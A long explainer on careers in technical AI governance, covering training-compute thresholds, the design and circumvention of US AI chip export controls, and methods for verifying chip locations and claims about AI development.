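# Technical AI governance careers: jobs that join engineering and policy

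## What technical AI governance is and which jobs it includes

Technical AI governance is the part of AI policy work that calls for engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Someone in the field might work out how an export rule should measure the speed of a chip, test whether a new AI model can help a user break into a computer network, or design a way for one country to check another's claims about its data centres. People in these jobs work for regulators, government testing institutes, research organisations, auditing firms and AI companies.

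The term "technical AI governance" is recent. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) searched two databases of academic papers for work on the technical side of AI governance or regulation, and no title or abstract matched. Their paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It uses "governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI, and "technical" to mean drawing on the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related subjects. The paper has 33 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, and its journal version of April 2025 contains 101 example research questions.

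On their account, such work helps policymakers see where they need to step in and judge the options, and it helps people enforce rules or comply with them. An analyst who follows the progress of AI video can warn of convincing fakes before they become common. A ministry may have to choose between requiring developers to register their models and requiring them to disclose information, and the better choice may depend on technical details. A law that requires outside audits achieves little until somebody has a reliable way to test a model from the outside. Technical details can also decide whether a rule works. After the US restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia was soon selling Chinese customers a chip with one specification altered to fall just under the limit, according to *Technical governance*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

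### Training, compute and thresholds

An AI model is a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Developers feed the model examples instead of writing its behaviour by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In the main stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then train the model further on selected material and reward it for good answers. This stage, post-training, uses less computing power and more human labour. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, content filters and other tools.

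Compute is the usual word for the processing power that all this uses, and people in the field also call the chips themselves compute. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP.

A rough calculation shows why developers need so many chips. Suppose one chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that speed because of delays in moving data. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about 7,900 years. A hundred thousand such chips, sharing the work at the same efficiency, would finish in 29 days. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* includes this figure from the same international report.

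Lawmakers have used these totals to set training-compute thresholds, which are amounts of training FLOP above which a law presumes that a model falls under stricter duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class "with systemic risk", according to *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's online guide to the law. The developer of such a model must, among other things, test it with standardised methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

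The AI Act sets a threshold for training compute because lawmakers considered compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's abilities, as they explain in *Recital 111* on the AI Act Service Desk. They noted that the full range of those abilities may become clearer only after the model reaches the market. A developer can count the training operations before then. But the count is a crude guide. Reuel and colleagues point out that a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one, and that it is unclear how much of the work around the main training run belongs in the total. The recital partly settles the second question by including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The total still misses the compute that newer models use while answering a question, which has become a large source of their gains. The Commission must amend the threshold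 when technology makes that necessary, so it needs people who can tell when to do so.

The more direct approach is to test the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It might consist of a hundred software flaws to find, or of conversations in which a tester tries to get instructions for making a poison. A bad score is harder to interpret than a good one, because the model may lack the ability or may have needed better elicitation, meaning instructions and tools that draw the ability out. A test of ability therefore gives a lower bound on what a model could do. A good score can also mislead, since the test questions may have been in the model's training data. Strong results under test conditions also don't reliably carry over to real use, a problem the international report calls the "evaluation gap".

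### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues sort the work by the abilities it gives people, which they call capacities. The jobs in the table are examples.

| Capacity | What it means | An example of a job |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding out what an AI system can do and what effects it has | A tester at a government institute gives a new model a series of hacking tasks and reports how many it completes |
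| Access | Letting outsiders examine models, data and records at an acceptable cost to privacy | A privacy engineer builds a service through which auditors can query a training dataset without seeing personal records |
| Verification | Checking whether a claim about an AI system is true | A hardware engineer times signals between an exported chip and trusted servers, to check the chip's stated location |
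| Security | Preventing people from using, stealing or altering an AI system without permission | A security specialist works out what protection a company needs against theft of its model's weights |
| Operationalisation | Turning legal and ethical aims into concrete procedures and standards | A member of a standards committee turns a legal duty of accuracy into tests that a company can run |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development and use are changing | An analyst estimates the compute behind each new model and projects the trend |

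Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, while checking the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification. The two may require quite different methods.

The other half of the scheme is a list of targets to which people apply these capacities: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment, which means the use of AI systems in the real world. Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to all four targets, while operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring are not tied to any one target. Verification therefore covers some very different problems. For data, it means proving what went into a model. For compute, it can mean locating a chip or showing what a data centre has been running. For models, it includes confirming a claimed property, and for deployment, it includes telling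 whether an image came from an AI. The paper's reading guide directs hardware engineers and cryptographers to the problem of locating chips, and machine-learning theorists to the problem of confirming model properties.

The scheme classifies problems and fits actual jobs only loosely. The capacities overlap, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, and the list is incomplete. A tester at a government institute may spend the morning on assessment and the afternoon negotiating access. Many of the tools in the paper were also hypothetical when it was written, so some of these jobs consist of finding out whether a tool can be built.

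### Regulators, testing institutes, standards bodies and think tanks

Much of what a specialist does in a working week depends on the powers of the employer.

Regulators can compel companies to act. In the EU, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Technical specialists at the AI Office gather evidence that may have to withstand a company's legal challenge. The most important regulator for chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

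Testing institutes measure models and advise governments on the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models but cannot compel access to them, so it relies on agreements with developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

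The American centre has changed its name more than once, which can make older documents confusing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to a note on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a tiny division without a permanent leader.

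A law typically states a duty in a sentence or two, and a standards body adds the detail that an engineer can follow. Two European committees, CEN and CENELEC, write that detail for the AI Act. Their work can become a harmonised standard, and a company that conforms to one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month.

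Think tanks have no formal power. Their staff study policy problems, publish proposals and brief officials, and they succeed when someone in government takes up their ideas. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a typical example, proposes a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators, on the premise that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

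In practice, these institutions overlap. NIST, for example, produces technical standards and houses the American testing centre. People also move between institutions. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, lists temporary secondments to the AI Office and part-time advisory posts alongside permanent jobs.

### How the work differs from safety research and from other policy work

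Safety researchers try to make AI systems safer, for example by training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A technical governance researcher might look for a way to let a regulator confirm that the model refuses reliably, or that the version on sale is the one the auditors tested. Reuel and colleagues draw the same distinction, and their definition of technical governance excludes work that directly improves a system's performance, safety or robustness. They concede that the boundary is least clear in security, where the same protection against theft makes a model safer and a rule about it harder to evade. Evaluation also seems to belong to both fields, since a company can use a test to improve its model and a government can use the same test to decide whether to intervene. 80,000 Hours advises that technical governance research needs many of the same skills as safety research.

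Most AI governance work is not technical and belongs to lawyers, economists, political scientists and philosophers. Measurement cannot determine which countries should have a say in international rules, or how much risk a society should accept for the sake of new medicines. Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", the habit of relying only on technical fixes for social problems, and note that some of the tools could be misused. For example, a chip feature that reveals a secret training run might also let a government spy on legitimate users. Reuel, Soder and colleagues warn that because industry shapes much AI research, a regulator that relies on technical experts may begin to think like the companies it oversees. Regulators therefore have reason to hire carefully, but without such experts they would have to rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

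Newcomers can also misjudge how much engineering a job involves. 80,000 Hours is enthusiastic about this career and considers people with the right skills scarce, but it cautions that some roles are less technical than they sound and involve more writing and talking about technical subjects than building things. Some people find that frustrating, while for others it's a better fit than full-time engineering. The job title is a poor guide. For example, the summary of an advertisement for a *Technical Governance Researcher* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board mentions technical analysis, policy design and stakeholder engagement, and the first task listed is analysing AI policies, standards and governance proposals.

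## Writing and enforcing rules on AI chips

Export control work is hard to do without engineering, because the rules are largely limits on figures from chip datasheets. An official who drafts such a rule has to decide what to control, find a property of it that exporters can measure, and set a limit. Exporters then apply for licences or try to get around the limit, and officials soon revise it.

### Choosing what to control

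An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Only compute is easy to withhold, as the researcher Lennart Heim explains in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. Anyone with access to data and algorithms can copy them, but chips are physical objects that several people can't use at once, and the advanced ones come from a small number of sources.

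An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a developer. A company such as Nvidia designs it, a contract manufacturer called a foundry makes it, and other firms package it, test it and build it into servers, most of which go to large data centres. A government can intervene at each handover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) began the current system. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. It also covered goods from foreign factories that use certain American technology or software. Without that provision, the rule would not have covered most advanced chips, which come from foundries outside the United States.

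A foundry may not know what a customer's design is for. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways they can show this for chips whose designers it has not approved or authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

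The drafter also has to decide which chips to leave uncontrolled. The 2022 rule cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as reasons for the controls. It targeted chips for data centres and supercomputers, where people train AI models and simulate nuclear explosions, but not the chips inside weapons. Heim points out that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine.

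### Measuring a chip

BIS needed a number that exporters could calculate before shipping. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles. Since 2023, BIS has called the product total processing performance (TPP).

Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes different number formats comparable. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter values, so a limit on operations alone would depend on the format. Nvidia's datasheet (2021) for the A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a TPP of 4,992.

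The technical notes to the rule define a chip's speed as its theoretical maximum with every processing unit running. BIS assumes this is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score applies. Only "dense" figures count, which exclude gains from sparsity, a feature that lets many AI chips skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed that results from sparsity. Using that figure from the A100 datasheet would give a TPP of 9,984, twice the correct value.

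Even so, exporters found more than one way to do the calculation, and BIS rewrote the notes a year later. Relying on published specifications lets anyone check the result, but it also lets a chip designer calculate exactly how much performance to remove to avoid the restrictions.

### The A100 and the A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

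Nvidia's replacement for Chinese customers was the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the data-centre version at the same 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP was also the same. But its links ran at 400 GB/s, which put it outside the rule.

Nvidia began producing the A800 in the third quarter of 2022, according to a company spokesperson quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. BIS did not release the rule until 7 October. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) reports that in late August the government sent Nvidia and its competitor AMD notices limiting their exports. Those notices may explain why Nvidia started production before the rule came out.

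A chip engineer who read the draft would probably have noticed that it restricted only chips that exceeded both of two limits. A maker can escape such a rule by lowering whichever of the two is easier to lower. Link speed is easy to lower because the maker can switch off some of the links and leave the arithmetic units unchanged.

The engineer would then have asked how much the buyer loses. During training, each chip does its share of the calculation, then exchanges results with the others. Suppose that one step consists of 100 milliseconds of calculation and an exchange of 10 gigabytes. The exchange takes about 17 milliseconds at 600 GB/s and 25 milliseconds at 400 GB/s, so the whole step is about 7% slower. Programmers can hide part of that delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating. Some ways of dividing up a model involve far more traffic and would slow down more, but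 a one-third cut in link speed doesn't make a chip one-third less useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came round to much the same view, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The 2023 revision and the H20

The 2023 rule dropped the link test. Buyers could also have got around a limit on TPP alone by getting the same total from more, smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

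The new limits had two tiers. The stricter tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lighter tier covered other chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send lighter-tier chips to China without a full licence if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. To spare ordinary graphics cards, BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was under 4,800.

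Nvidia prepared three more chips for China. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* took their specifications from a reseller's listing, and each chip's TPP can be calculated from the listed speeds.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second, 16 bits, dense | TPP | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Outside the 2022 rule because of its slower links; restricted from November 2023 |
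| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just under 2,400, so it escapes the 2023 limits if its density is below 3.2 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | Escapes if its density is below 3.2, which takes at least 598 square millimetres of silicon |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | Just under 1,600, so its density makes no difference |

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100, the full version sold elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, describes Nvidia in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

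By those measures the H20 was a weak chip, since the H100 had 6.68 times its speed. Yet SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the new chips for China would run a large language model over 20% faster than the H100. This is possible because generating text for a single user depends mainly on how fast the chip can read memory. For each piece of text, the chip has to read roughly all of the model's weights once, and it does only a little arithmetic with each. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 could read 4 terabytes a second, so the reading would take 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic about half a millisecond. An A100 would need 34 milliseconds for the reading. The H20 could therefore answer a single user about twice as fast as the older A100, despite having less than half its arithmetic speed. The advantage shrinks when a company serves many users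 at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them.

An engineer could have done this calculation before BIS published the rule, which set no limit on memory speed. The drafters had aimed the revision at chips for training, and the H20 was poor at that. This aim became too narrow when developers began to gain a lot from compute used while a model answers. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 too.

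The floor of 1,600 had a similar weakness. An L2 falls just below it, but ten L2s have a combined TPP of 15,440, close to that of one H100. Ten separate cards with slow memory would perform worse than one H100, but a drafter would want to know how much worse before choosing the floor. An engineer could help find out by designing the best chip that the draft would still allow, since the manufacturers' engineers will do the same.

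### Licensing sales

The limits determine which sales need a licence. The review policy affects which applications are likely to succeed, and it changed sharply for advanced chips going to China in the winter of 2025–26. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. The following month BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) names both chips as examples and sets a limit on memory bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds had left out.

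The sparsity footnote also affects whether the H200 qualifies. Nvidia's H200 page lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, a figure that assumes sparsity. The dense speed is half that, and multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Using the listed speed would give 31,664, and the chip would appear not to qualify.

Besides a low enough score, an applicant has to show that the Chinese buyer has adopted compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has verified the chip's performance and security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Because exporters have to vouch for these facts, the full title of ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns them of new compliance burdens and "certification risk". Applications to send the same chips to China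 from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so a chip made in Asia has to travel to America before it can go to China under the easier policy.

By BIS's measure, the H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20. Technical staff can calculate how much computing power a limit allows, but they can't work out from datasheets how much it should allow. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". That depends on Chinese companies buying the chips. When the new policy came out, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a statement by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was rejecting the H200.

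### Diversion and remote access

Some buyers get restricted chips through another country. By 2023, BIS was citing credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to many more countries and gave exporters five new "red flags" to watch for. It also changed the export filing requirements to make shipments of advanced chips easier to see.

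An analyst can compare records like these with a country's data centre capacity. Suppose customs data show 100,000 A100s arriving in a small country. The largest version draws up to 400 watts, according to its datasheet, so the chips alone could use 40 megawatts, before cooling. If the country's known data centres can supply only 15 megawatts, the chips may be in storage, in a facility the analyst has missed, or somewhere else. The calculation proves nothing by itself, but an investigator can use it to decide which importer to question.

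Exporters do much of the checking. BIS requires them to assess the information that reaches them in the normal course of business, but not to collect a statement from every computer user in China. One company pointed out that such statements go out of date. A customer's computer may be below the limit for a supercomputer at the time of sale, and the customer can quietly enlarge it later with parts from another supplier. This is one argument for chips that can report their location after the sale, which the Chip Security Act would require. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025.

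In November 2026, House Democrats were seeking records on a Singapore case involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

A Chinese developer that can't import a chip may also be able to rent one in a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. A comment on the 2022 rule described this gap in the rules and mentioned BIS's own opinions on cloud computing from 2009 and 2011. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the industry for suggestions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, as 80,000 Hours reports.

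The regulation came ten months after that vote. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" compute to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) emphasises the closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

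Much of the enforcement will now depend on establishing who a cloud customer really is. For example, an operator has to trace a start-up in Singapore through its shareholders to a parent company, then judge whether the computing power the start-up rents amounts to a significant quantity. Tracing ownership requires people who can read company registers, and engineers can help judge the quantity by converting chips and hours into a total number of operations.

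### Posts at BIS, in think tanks and in companies

Within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Information Technology Controls Division was the contact point for the 2023 chip rule. A technical specialist in such an office drafts definitions and helps judge whether a product falls under them. Much of the work is explaining the rules to the public. BIS received over 100 written questions before its public briefing on the 2022 rule (BIS, 2022). The formal consultation then brought 43 relevant comments on 78 topics, and BIS answered each topic in print. One commenter thought that only a small group of people could fully understand the rule, and another that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on it. BIS disputed the first complaint but simplified the text.

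Secrecy makes the rules harder to draft. BIS said it issued the 2022 rule without a public draft because even a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It did consult industry experts through its technical advisory committees. Those experts know the products best, but many work for companies that the rules could hurt.

BIS may have too few chip engineers to check the advice it receives. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that the Commerce Department lacks the technical depth for its AI duties, which include creating and enforcing export controls. Federal hiring rules slow recruitment, and new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government staff. The paper proposes an outside laboratory that the department would fund but that could recruit on terms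 closer to industry's. One of the laboratory's tasks would be to determine whether particular models or hardware might warrant controls. A pilot would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also doesn't do all the drafting. According to its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November 2026 rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Someone who wants to shape these rules might therefore do better in one of those offices, at least for now.

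Think-tank researchers have more freedom to publish. They can work out which products a proposed limit would miss, estimate how many chips are being diverted through a country, or suggest a better measure. 80,000 Hours says that one substantial, widely read analysis of a specific technical issue can establish a newcomer as credible. Commercial analysts do similar work for investors and the industry. For example, SemiAnalysis described the H20 chip while Nvidia still had only samples.

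Companies need specialists in both compliance and engineering. Compliance staff at a chip maker or server company classify products, screen buyers and prepare licence applications, and the volume can be very large. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of individual items of hardware, software and technology. Cloud companies abroad now have reason to hire compliance staff as well. Product engineers use the same formulas to design products that the company may still sell. This is legal, and it is good preparation for a job at BIS, because an engineer who has designed a chip to fit under one limit knows where the next is likely to be weak.

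For these tasks, it helps to know chip architecture well enough to tell which specification limits which kind of work. Memory speed, for example, limits how fast a chip can answer a single user. It also helps to know the supply chain, including who handles a chip and who could check it. For investigations, experience with trade data and company ownership may be worth more than either kind of knowledge.

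### How long controls on compute can work

Heim argues for governing AI through compute partly because few organisations use large amounts of it. In 2023 he estimated that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. A government could reach most of them through the cloud companies. He suggested a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, perhaps voluntary at first.

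He also accepts that such controls may not work forever. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on how better training algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A model that needs a supercomputer to train today might eventually need only a home computer. According to the interview's introduction, that point is only a decade or two away. A government could not track every home computer without intolerable intrusion.

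Heim replied that the frontier moves as well. He said the compute used for the largest models had been doubling every six months, faster than the compute needed for a given ability had been falling. At that pace it grows about a thousandfold in five years, so the richest developers would stay well ahead. They, or governments, could use their stronger models to defend against misuse of the weaker ones.

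The two positions are compatible. If the compute needed for a particular ability fell threefold each year, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 41 after five years. The largest developers would be far ahead by then, and many people could afford 41 chips. If that ability were helping someone build a biological weapon, the developers' lead would matter only if a stronger model could prevent an attack. Heim called this part of the discussion speculation and claimed only that controls on compute would gain time.

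Exporters raised a different limit in their comments to BIS, arguing that if American rules reach too far, foreign companies will design American parts out of their products and Chinese suppliers will fill the gap. Controls would then become less effective even if algorithms stopped improving. BIS answered that it was watching for signs of this. The H200 policy can be read as an attempt to slow the process by keeping Chinese customers on American hardware, but those customers get more compute in the meantime, which the controls were supposed to prevent. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how soon China could make enough good chips of its own, and people who follow its factories closely can at least narrow that estimate.

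Heim was cautious about technical fixes in the chips themselves. Policymakers "just always love hardware", he said, but computer security is in a terrible state, and someone with physical possession of a chip has many ways to tamper with it. He preferred to keep chips in well-run data centres and sell access to them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time and nobody can recall an exported chip. The rule of November 2026 doesn't quite fit this view, since it restricts rented access much as it restricts shipments. But it does address a weakness in his proposal, which is that providers normally can't see what their customers are computing. Cloud customers expect privacy, and a provider normally sees only how many chips they use and for how long, though Heim thought even this information would be very useful.

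## Designing ways to verify claims about AI development

Cloud providers normally can't see what their customers compute, and governments know even less about data centres abroad. Verification researchers look for ways to check claims about these computations, preferably without seeing the models, code and customer data a developer wants to protect. They call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. These might be a chip buyer and an export-control agency, or two governments that have signed a treaty but don't trust each other.

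### From a claim to a tested device

A project starts by wording the claim precisely, because most of what politicians want to know can't be checked as stated. An engineer can't measure whether "We are not building dangerous AI" is true, so the project might instead test a narrower claim, such as "No training run at this site has exceeded 10^25 FLOP."

The researcher then lists the evidence that a forbidden run would leave behind, such as chips, electricity use, network traffic, records and employees who know about it. Sometimes crude evidence is enough. A thousand chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second, need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If a verifier can establish that a site opened six months ago and has never held more than a thousand such chips, the verifier can confirm the claim without inspecting any code. A hundred thousand chips could finish the same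 run in three days, so at a site of that size the verifier also needs some account of what the chips did.

That account will contain trade secrets, which are usually protected with hashes, short codes that a program computes from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A prover can hand over hashes of its records every day and keep the records themselves private. If the verifier later asks about a particular day, the prover has to produce data that match that day's hash, so it can't alter the records after handing over the hash.

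Someone then builds a prototype, and other people try to break it. Few projects have got that far. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews. It concluded that many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. The paper divides the problem into four claims, and the table adds examples of evidence for each.

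| Claim | Evidence a verifier might use |
|---|---|
| The developer produced this model, or these outputs, in the way it says | Training records, and a rerun of parts of the work |
| The model has the required properties, such as a low score on a weapons test | A test that runs on the real model without exposing it |
| Declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres | Chip logs, network traffic, power use |
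| Nobody has a large hidden data centre | Chip locations, sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers |

Solving one row may achieve little by itself. For example, perfect records from every known data centre would reveal nothing about an unknown one. The technical governance team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar division in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), with separate goals for locating chips, verifying that known chips are not being used for large training runs, and verifying that model evaluations are authentic.

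Some claims can't currently be verified. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to another party. The brief considers the amount, use and location of computing power much more promising to verify, for much the same reasons that Heim gives for controlling chips.

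### Locating a chip

Methods for verifying that a chip is where its buyer said it would be are the closest to practical use. Smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise cautions that such estimates extrapolate from known cases, which are an unknown share of the total.

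AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is an unreliable way to locate AI chips, because attackers can fake its signals and real ones often can't get through a data centre's walls. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five kinds of method, including video inspections and sending chips back by post for examination, on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timed signals met all four criteria.

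In the timed method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it and sends back the signed number, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, or 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. Since the signal must travel both ways, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away.

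Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the buyer declared a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The answer shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, but it can't confirm that the chip is in Malaysia, because much of western Indonesia is also within the circle. Each additional landmark would add another circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

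The calculation assumes that nothing on the route is faster than fibre. A radio signal travels at nearly 300,000 km per second, which would stretch the limit to 1,500 km. The calculation also assumes that the server's clock and position are right, and that the reply came from the chip in question. Indirect cables and slow processing only add delay, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. A regulator can therefore rely on a short delay as evidence that a chip is nearby far more than it can rely on a long one as evidence of wrongdoing. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles for the best achievable accuracy. That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, which a few detours or busy routers could easily add.

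The idea has moved quickly for this field. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the think tank IAPS judged delay-based schemes the most promising approach. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delays with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. It will also send people to check sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia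 GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

Those visits matter because a smuggler can keep a chip offline. The verifier then has a list of chips that don't respond, some of which will be broken or in storage. CSET's researchers recommend physical inspection to follow up on these chips. Inspection seems to be poor value as a first check, because in more than 10 million simulated scenarios it never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. That ranking doesn't depend on one particular choice of costs, but an error in an assumption shared by all the simulations would affect every result.

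### An attempt to identify chips without a key

A location check fails if somebody can copy the chip's secret key to another device, which then responds in its place. Manufacturers didn't design the key's protection to withstand an expert who has the chip in a laboratory. In a small example of research on this problem, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), the researchers tried to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead.

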